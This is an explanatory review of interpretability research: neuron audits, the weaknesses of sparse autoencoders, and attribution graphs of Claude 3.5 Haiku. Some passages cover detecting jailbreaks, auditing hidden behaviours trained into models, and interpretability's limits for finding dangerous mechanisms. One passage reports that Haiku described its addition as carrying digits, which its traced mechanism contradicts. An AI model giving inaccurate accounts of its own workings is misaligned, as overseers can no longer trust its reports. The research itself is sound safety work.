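The later of the first two audits used much better AI tools and asked a different question. Both audits concern the same model, so better architecture cannot explain the difference between their results. Sampling error doesn't explain it either, because the margin with 500 neurons is only about 4 percentage points.

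To see how much the question matters, suppose a neuron outputs 10 on one text in a thousand, all of them about chess. On a tenth of the other texts it outputs 2 for no reason anyone can identify, and otherwise it outputs 0. "Chess" describes every strong activation, so the neuron has one main meaning and would pass the 2026 test. It would fail the 2023 test because the weak activations are so much more common that the label captures only about 21 per cent of the variance.

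The Qwen3-32B audit, of a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also changed the unit. Many current language models calculate a neuron's activation by multiplying two numbers:

activation = s(g) × u

Both g and u are weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. The function s keeps the result near zero when g is negative, so g acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as u and may be strongly positive or negative. Cammarata calls these two ends the neuron's poles and counts them separately. A neuron that detects chess at one pole and rain at the other therefore counts as two successes.

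If 10 per cent of poles lack a single main job, between 10 and 20 per cent of neurons have at least one such pole, depending on how often both poles of a neuron lack one. Cammarata estimates that about 7 per cent of poles have two related jobs and that he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. He describes the audit as preliminary, and the figures depend on where he sets his thresholds. Mowshowitz thinks the essay is solid and important, but points out that nobody has measured a like-for-like rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent.

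A better comparison would apply the same test to the old and new explanations. Researchers could score the new explanations of GPT-2 XL by the old measure, or use today's tools to judge whether the 2023 explanations identify one main meaning. Either would show how much of the rise comes from better explanations and how much from a looser standard.

### A common property or a stretched label

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

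*The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, describes a hypothetical neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, racing bicycle parts, warships, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin. Italy produces all of them, though the list seems arbitrary until one knows that. The essay uses the example to show that a neuron may follow categories that people don't think of, but it also unintentionally shows how easily an ingenious person can find something in common among eight unrelated things. Most of them come from many other countries as well.

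A label is more useful if it also predicts what won't activate the neuron. "Made in Italy" implies that the neuron will fire for Italian cheese but not for a German sports car. If the neuron fires for the German car too, a researcher could keep the explanation by changing the label to "European exports", but each such change makes the label rule out less. The researcher can guard against this by writing the label down before looking at the test examples, and by including some that resemble known activating examples but should not activate the neuron.

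Cammarata describes a neuron whose label was hard to stretch to fit the evidence. It fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable to people. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". He could not have chosen the decoded text to suit the label, because Base64 decoding has only one answer. It remains to check how often encoded addresses that do not excite the neuron also contain "pr", since it is a common pair of letters in English.

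Null baselines help with the same problem. The researcher could mix the top images of two unrelated neurons, or take the top images for a random direction in the activations, and ask the same person or AI system for a common property. If they find convincing labels for these images as often as for those of real neurons, a convincing label is no evidence that a neuron has one meaning. This test matters more now that AI systems write many of the explanations, because they can propose far more candidate labels than a person would.

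Nanda has a second objection, which would apply even if every label were accurate. The Hindustan Times reports his worry that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might take part in something dangerous when it fires with another, apparently harmless neuron. Head Topics reports his view that a full understanding requires explaining how neurons connect to form circuits. The "main job" standard doesn't address this concern, because it allows offshoots and rare uses, which may be the ones that matter for safety.

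Cammarata answers that explanations constrain each other, like crossword entries. If a neuron's label is wrong, it should clash with the labels of the neurons it receives from and sends to, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding one part. Whether a wrong label clashes in practice depends on how specific the labels are, and a label like "pointed objects" is compatible with many neighbours. In the last step of his argument, Cammarata suggests that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, but he marks this as highly speculative.

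### The companion paper

The technical paper that several early critics were waiting for appeared on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Cammarata, report that neurons in language models are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They address some of the objections directly by including random directions as a baseline and by testing descriptions in several ways, such as predicting how a neuron will fire and constructing new inputs for it. Predicting how a neuron will fire is closer to the 2023 test than counting its main meanings is.

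Tigges and colleagues also sort a neuron's activations by the circuits involved, rather than asking whether the neuron has one meaning. For each activation, they look for the small circuit around the neuron that is involved, then group these circuits into what they call modes. A neuron may have one mode, mostly one, or several. One of their neurons responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Their method records both modes, whereas an audit of each neuron's main function might count this one only as a Colorado neuron. The paper comes from the company whose essay it supports, so replication by others would strengthen the evidence considerably.

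### Circuits in the neuron basis

Researchers had begun to build circuits from neurons before Cammarata's essay. Arora and others (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced which neurons in the feed-forward blocks contribute to a particular answer. They found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether the model made a verb agree with its subject. They also studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step, from the city to its state, and changing them changed the answer. The circuits were about as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features.

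A small circuit doesn't require monosemantic neurons. Even if 4e:55 did mix cats with cars, it could still belong to a small circuit for recognising cats, and on a picture of a cat it would be clear which meaning applied. The work of Arora and others therefore supports using neurons as the parts of a circuit, but it doesn't show which explanation of polysemantic neurons is right.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, comes closer to that question by examining both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's calculation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the program is John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". An automated description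 based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention the name.

In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This independently supports the view that most mixing has a reason behind it. But the finding only covers single occasions, so a neuron could still serve one purpose at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Facts can therefore be spread across many neurons, as the editing experiments suggested, and still be interpretable.

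*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by the same researchers, tested neurons as tools. Neurons chosen for their apparent meaning detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. A neuron can be a good detector even if it has a second, rare use, because it only has to be right most of the time. But someone trying to rule out a hidden behaviour would also need to know about the rare use.

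## Sparse autoencoder features: tools or parts of the mechanism

Many researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a long list. In 2023 and 2024, researchers at Anthropic suggested that these entries might be the model's own features, which would make them better parts for circuit explanations than neurons. Later tests found that the entries depend on the random initialization of training and on the length of the list, and that some do not activate on inputs that their labels describe. The entries can still help researchers find things to investigate, even if they are not the model's real units.

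### Training a dictionary

The first half of a sparse autoencoder, the encoder, takes x, the list of numbers that a model holds for one token at one layer. It turns x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every number is zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

rebuilt x = W₂f + b₂

Researchers call each entry of f a latent. Each latent has its own direction, a column of the matrix W₂, and together these directions form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds up the results. A latent is part of the autoencoder, so researchers need experiments to find out whether it matches a feature of the model.

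Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss as small as possible over many activations:

loss = ‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes active latents, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every direction is fixed at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the latents' values.

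In the earlier two-neuron example of superposition, a cat produced the activations (0.87, 0.5). With λ = 0.1, an autoencoder could represent the cat in several ways.

| Active latents | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One for each neuron, at 0.87 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| One in the cat's direction, at 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One in the cat's direction, at 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |

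Training therefore favours a latent for cats over a latent for each neuron, although nobody has labelled any images. The penalty also pushes values below their true level, as the last row shows. Newer versions avoid this. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each token, and JumpReLU autoencoders set a latent to zero when it falls below a learned threshold.

### The claim and the steering evidence

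Bricken and others conjectured in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that a large enough dictionary might identify a model's true features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and others applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They also steered the model by holding latents at chosen values while it ran. When they held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge far above its normal range, the model generated text describing itself as the bridge.

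Steering is better evidence than a plausible label because it tests what the label predicts. But it shows only that adding a direction has the expected effect. The model might normally represent the concept by several directions that the latent combines, and setting the latent far above its normal range puts the model in a state it would not otherwise reach. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, so successful steering is not evidence for latents over neurons.

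In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) distinguish three properties that a model's true units should have. The set of units should be unique and complete, and each unit should be atomic, meaning that it doesn't break down into smaller ones. Researchers have tested these properties and three related claims.

| Claim about latents | Test |
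|---|---|
| They are unique | Train again from a different random start |
| They are complete | Compare dictionaries of different sizes |
| They are atomic | Try to break them down into simpler parts |
| They are active whenever their labels apply | Compare them with labelled examples |
| Their high scores reflect what the model has learned | Repeat the method on a model with random weights |
| They are useful in practice | Compare them with simpler methods on the same task |

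### Training again from a different start

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on a feed-forward block of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same text in the same order, but they started from different random weights. Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one autoencoder with one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest overall similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two latents' directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

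A latent counted as shared between two autoencoders if the encoder and the decoder both matched it to the same latent in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of latents met this standard, and in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent did. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the latents in a dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

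Many unmatched latents had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activity well, but the latent paired with it in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. So a single training run can miss interpretable latents that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries agreed less with each other, whereas they should agree more if they were approaching a true list.

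How consistently a latent reappears across training runs depends on the type of autoencoder. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs contained a similar one, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. About 52 per cent were stable and 10 per cent unstable. When they used the penalty in the loss function above instead of TopK, with a similar number of active latents, 81 per cent were stable and only 0.3 per cent unstable. However, the reconstruction explained less of the variance, 83 per cent compared with 89 per cent for TopK.

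A researcher can get more consistent latents by accepting a less accurate reconstruction. Consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a unique set of units, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

### Reproducible subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues also partly defend the method by showing that most of what the dictionary captures about the model recurs. Removing stable latents made both the reconstruction and the model's predictions from it much worse. Removing four times as many unstable latents did far less damage. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words.

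One proposal is that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same region. Two people can describe the same point on a map with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Similarly, the directions of the unstable latents in one run gave a good approximation of the region that the unstable latents in other runs covered.

To check that this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. The autoencoders also found the plane, but not the individual features in it, whose latents reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

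Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not explain every unstable latent in a language model. The region in GPT-2 is also much larger than a plane, taking up about 60 per cent of the available dimensions by one measure. A reproducible region is not much help to someone who wants to build a circuit from individual latents, because saying that a region affects the answer is a weaker claim than saying that one latent detects legal citations and another uses it.

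More training data helps only up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already fairly close to the reference's. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same latents.

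Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, as the data grow, training on a random fraction of them gives the same latents as training on all of them, under certain conditions. These include that training finds the best solution and that the latents are identifiable, which here means that every best solution contains the same ones. At least one condition may fail in practice, because in the GPT-2 experiments the share of unstable latents fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8 per cent, even with 10 billion tokens. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to training not finding the best solution, since the loss function has many local optima in which it can get stuck. The map example illustrates a failure of identifiability.

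### Larger dictionaries

Bricken and others had noticed that latents split as dictionaries grow. For example, one latent for Base64 text became three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting alone need not be a problem, since a biologist can study mammals as a group or cats and dogs separately. But Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries differ from smaller ones in two other ways.

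Researchers trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. If adding a latent reduced the smaller autoencoder's error, the latent had supplied information that the smaller one lacked. If the error increased, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these was for the phrase "make sure". The smaller autoencoder's error was 0.48 higher than the larger one's on text where this latent was inactive, and 0.77 higher where it was active. The smaller autoencoder was therefore incomplete, and the same pattern recurred as the autoencoders grew.

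Larger dictionaries also contain latents that look like combinations. In the two-neuron example, an image with a cat and a car gives the activations (0, 1). With one latent for cats and one for cars, the penalty is 0.2. A larger dictionary has room for a third latent in the direction (0, 1), and using it alone halves the penalty to 0.1. This latent lowers the loss even if the network represents cats and cars separately and never uses the combination.

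To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents from the first. It described each direction using about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. The entries for an Albert Einstein latent included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given explanations of the entries for one latent, GPT-4o-mini picked that latent's explanation from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

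These results show that many directions are close to sums of simpler ones, but they are weaker evidence that the model treats Einstein as such a sum. The second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and its training favours the same kinds of solution as the first's. Some of its entries may also capture things associated with a concept rather than parts of it. The latent for the Android operating system, for example, broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

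The finding about completeness is stronger because it concerns information that a dictionary visibly lacks. Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. They are unsure whether a model has a unique set of basic units.

### General latents with gaps

A latent may have a convincing label and still fail to activate on some inputs that the label covers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. One latent in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B activated on most words starting with S but not on "short", which activated a different latent.

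This happens because of the loss function. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by the direction (1, 0) and "is the word 'short'" by (0, 1). The word "short" then produces the activations (1, 1), because it also starts with S. The autoencoder can reconstruct these activations exactly in two ways.

- It can activate a latent for each feature at 1, with a penalty of 0.2.
- It can activate a single latent that points halfway between them, at 1.41, with a penalty of 0.141.

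The second option incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, and it leaves the general latent inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one's function. They produced it in artificial data with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature failed to activate where both were present.

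Ablation experiments also tested whether the model used the information in the specific latent. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Ablating the same latent without the part that pointed in the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. It also occurred in the type that penalizes active latents, which Gerasimov and colleagues found the most stable. A circuit that relied on the S latent would be wrong about "short", and tests on other S words would not reveal the error. The problem is more serious for a latent labelled "deception", because nobody has a complete list of cases to check it against.

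*From Approximation to Emergence* describes an extreme case in which two features always occur together. A method that only tries to reconstruct activations cannot then separate them reliably without further assumptions. Newer architectures add such assumptions. Matryoshka autoencoders require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself, which makes a general latent in that part less able to leave gaps. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought that this design had made substantial progress on absorption and on combined latents. *Tree SAE* (2026) tries to learn the hierarchy of features explicitly. These designs should help if features form the kind of hierarchy they assume.

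### Networks with random weights

Researchers usually have a language model explain each latent and then score the explanation, as in the 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL's neurons. In one common test, they give the scoring model the explanation and some text with highlighted words, and it predicts whether the latent was active on those words.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). In many settings, the explanations scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The scores fell almost to chance in a control where each occurrence of a word received a new random list of numbers, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure. Measures of reconstruction showed a similar pattern.

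A random network can still pass on structure from its input. If the word "serendipitous" always enters as the same list of numbers, a random layer will turn it into another consistent pattern, and a latent can learn to detect that pattern. The explanation "active on the word 'serendipitous'" would be true, but it would not describe anything the network had learned.

Heap and colleagues found signs of this difference. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect of more abstract features, whereas in random models they mostly still responded to one word or a few. The gap in explanation scores between trained and random models was also wider for the smallest models, and Bricken and others had found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. So Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score does not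 show that latents reflect learned computation, not that latents from trained models are meaningless.

Stability is a more informative test here. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although explanations of the latents could still score highly. This supports the view that stable latents reflect something the trained model has learned.

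Randomizing the autoencoder instead of the model tests whether learning the dictionary matters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with ones whose encoder or decoder kept its random starting weights. In a test where a classifier could use five latents to detect a concept, the partly random versions did only 3 to 8 per cent worse. Success on this test is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

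### DeepMind's comparison with simple probes

Even if latents are not the model's true units, they might be close enough to be useful. In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. They trained classifiers on some datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), then tested them on others. They expected latents to have an advantage on the new prompts because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should have fewer opportunities to learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

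The baseline was a linear probe on all the model's activations at one layer. It almost always scored harmful prompts higher than harmless ones, averaging 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best single latent did worse, even on the training examples. Classifiers with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

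One reason is that the autoencoders lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new prompts than one trained on the originals. Smith and colleagues list other possible reasons. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help. Or the dictionary may represent accidental differences as clearly as relevant ones.

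The result therefore counts against using these latents as detectors, but it is only indirect evidence about whether they are the model's units. A probe also learns from labelled examples, while an autoencoder learns its dictionary before anyone has chosen a task. That difference makes it unsurprising that the probe did better on familiar prompts, so its better performance on new prompts is more informative.

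Other comparisons had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) notes that earlier successes, such as using latents to remove bias from classifiers, were single examples with baselines of varying rigour. In its own experiments, adding latents to a set of simple methods did not consistently improve performance. The same researchers write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

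Smith and colleagues decided to make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing these studies and their own. They did not conclude that the method was useless, and they admitted that it is hard to tell its fixable problems from its fundamental ones.

### Exploring without true units

Smith and colleagues did find one use for latents in the same project. One of the latents that best separated their harmful and harmless examples seemed to detect question marks. This led them to realise that only the harmless examples contained questions, and they corrected the data. The correction also helped their linear probe, which could otherwise have learned to treat questions as harmless.

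This would have worked even if the latent were not a true unit of the model. The latent gave the researchers a hypothesis they could check by reading the examples, and if it had been misleading, they would have lost a few minutes. A probe for harmful intent would have led them to the hypothesis less directly, because it gives one score and no list of possible reasons. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods could also find flaws of this kind in datasets, so even here the latent may just be more convenient.

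*BehaviorBox* (2025) uses an autoencoder to find kinds of text on which one language model does better than another. The input combines a contextual representation of each word with the probabilities the language models assigned to it. Because this input does not come from a single layer of a single model, the autoencoder's latents have no set of model units to match. The latents are useful if they pick out coherent kinds of text on which the models differ, and researchers can check this directly.

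The title of a 2025 paper by Peng and others recommends this approach: *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe is usually a better choice than autoencoder latents for detecting a known concept when labelled examples are available. Latents are more helpful when nobody knows what to look for.

### Present standing

The evidence suggests that current sparse autoencoders do not find a unique and complete set of a model's units. The evidence that their latents are not atomic is weaker, because it relies on another autoencoder to decompose them. None of these tests shows that models lack such units, and better architectures may come closer to finding them. But we have no list of a model's true features to compare a dictionary with, so a dictionary could be wrong even if every training run produced the same one.

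The evidence for many individual latents is stronger than the evidence for the claim about the whole set. A latent probably reflects something the model has learned if it recurs across runs, disappears when the model's weights are random, and has the predicted effect when an experimenter changes it. Its label may still be too broad, since none of these checks would reveal absorption.

Two researchers who study the same model work with the same neurons and attention heads, but if each trains an autoencoder, they may get different latents. A circuit made of latents is therefore partly a claim about the autoencoder that produced them. To make it a claim about the model, researchers would need to find the same circuit with a second autoencoder or show that its predictions hold when no autoencoder is used.

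## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku: explanations offered as hypotheses

An attribution graph is a diagram of how parts of a language model seem to influence one another, and finally the next word, on a single prompt. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The parts come from a learned dictionary, so the researchers treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on Haiku itself. They found, for example, that Haiku can pick a rhyme before it writes the line and that it adds numbers by two routes at once. Other groups have explained addition in other models differently, though only some of the differences are disagreements.

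### From a model to a graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) start by training a transcoder, which reads the input of a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output using many features, few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder instead reconstructs a layer's own activations. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can add to the outputs of that layer's block and all later ones. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

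1. The researchers substitute the transcoder for the feed-forward blocks and keep the attention heads. This is the replacement model.
2. For a chosen prompt, they fix each head's attention at the values it had in the original model. They also add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to predict.
3. They calculate how much every active feature, input token and error node contributes to each later feature and to the answer.
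4. They remove the least influential nodes and group similar features by hand.

The contribution in step 3 is a simple product:

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

For example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, a "say a capital" feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 1, and an error node that adds 1. Its total input is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. The researchers can trace the first two contributions further back, for instance from "Texas" to "Dallas", but not the third, because error nodes have no inputs and no interpretation.

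The error nodes make the replacement's output identical to the original model's on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work alike. Without error nodes, the replacement for a small 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Those prompts excluded the easiest tokens, which the model predicted with at least 80 per cent confidence.

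### Testing a graph on the original model

The Dallas graph contains a two-step path, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested the two-step path by suppressing the "Texas" features in Haiku and activating "California" features found on a prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". Arora and others traced circuits through neurons, without a replacement model, and also found an intermediate step for the state, so this kind of finding does not depend on the transcoder.

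Not every successful intervention is informative. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting the answer. The experimenters hold the feed-forward outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, and in *Circuit Tracing* they also keep attention fixed. Suppressing A is then almost certain to reduce B, whatever the original model normally does. The informative result is whether C and the answer also change.

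Lindsey and colleagues also had some freedom that makes success easier. They typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. To change an answer, they often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values because setting them to zero was not enough. But they chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not fit the labels to the results. They put most weight on changes in the model's output.

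### Choosing "rabbit" before writing the line

When given the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line describing the man's hunger as "like a starving rabbit".

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team expected to show that Haiku does not plan. They thought it would write word by word and choose a rhyming word only at the end of the line, with one path supplying the sound and another the meaning. But the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them, and they promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

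The two accounts predict different results when an experimenter changes the features at the line break.

| Experiment | Prediction if Haiku improvises | Prediction if Haiku plans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress "rabbit" at the line break | The last word stays the same | The line ends in another rhyme | The line ended in "habit" |
| Activate "green" at the line break | The last word stays the same | The line leads up to "green" | The line led up to "green" |
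| Make the change at other tokens instead | The last word changes if the token is near the end | The change comes too late or too early | No effect |
| Suppress "rabbit" and look at the middle of the line | The words stay the same | The words change to suit the new ending | "Like" gave way to wording that suits "habit" |

The third result is especially useful because a feature that made "green" more likely everywhere should also have worked later in the line. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. One line they list as a success after activating "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

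The 70 per cent figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan that an experimenter supplies, not how often it makes one. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku does not always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words, so it is unclear how common planning is. The experiments on the carrot couplet are good evidence of planning in that poem, especially the one in which suppressing "rabbit" changed earlier words.

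### Adding 36 and 59

When Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", the graph divides into two main paths.

- The size path starts from features for numbers near 36 and near 60, which activate a feature for sums near 92.
- The last-digit path starts from features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9. They activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. An estimate off by less than 5 is therefore good enough if the last digit is right.

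The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why such a step is necessary in a network whose units add up their inputs and are active when the total is positive. Suppose one unit received separate inputs from the two numbers and was active whenever they summed to 5. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would both be positive. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, so together they would come to the same positive amount. At least one of them would therefore be positive, and the unit would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore needs a first set of units to recognise particular combinations, and a second set can then group those with the same sum.

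Suppressing the features for a final 6 or 9 weakened the whole last-digit path and left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, as the graph predicts. With 6 suppressed, Haiku answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. With 9 suppressed it answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2, so adding the remaining digit to itself does not explain both answers. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing much from the exact wrong answers. The separation of the two paths is better supported than any account of what a damaged path computes.

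The same features also work outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku has to predict the year 1995, which is 36 more than 1959. The "6 + 9" feature was active there, and replacing it with a "9 + 9" feature changed the prediction to 1998. The explanation therefore applies beyond prompts like "36+59=", which counters a possible objection that the feature only recognises a format.

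When the researchers asked Haiku how it had reached 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, a procedure that does not appear in the graph.

Addition is unusually easy to check because the researchers could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. When they had looked only at ordinary text, they made many labelling mistakes, such as taking a "6 + 9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5. No complete plot is available for features concerning harmful requests or unfamiliar names, so similar mistakes there would be harder to find.

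### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their judgement, not a measured success rate, and the published examples come from the successes. They add that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic reports that understanding the circuits took people a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

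Ameisen and colleagues give examples of several kinds of failure.

- Attention: the graphs show what information heads move, but not why they attend where they do. On "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which older work on induction heads had explained.
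- Errors: on a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could not trace what had led Haiku to refuse.
- Inactive features: Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default and which a familiar name suppresses. A graph normally shows only active features, so it leaves out the ones that a familiar name has switched off.
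- Narrow features: on twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", no single feature was active every time. The researchers deal with this by grouping features by hand, which makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

The first kind of failure matters when comparing these graphs with earlier circuit work. The main steps in the indirect-object circuit change where heads attend, so a graph that holds attention patterns fixed would miss much of that circuit.

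These gaps make the method less useful for safety checks. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no sign of a dangerous mechanism would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily have missed one.

### The same output by a different mechanism

A replacement model can also produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original model's. Suppose that in the original, feature A activates B, which activates C, and that B and C both affect the answer. A cross-layer feature can read A and write the later effects of B and C directly. The two models then give the same output on every normal prompt. But blocking B in the original also stops C from activating, and the replacement has no separate B to block.

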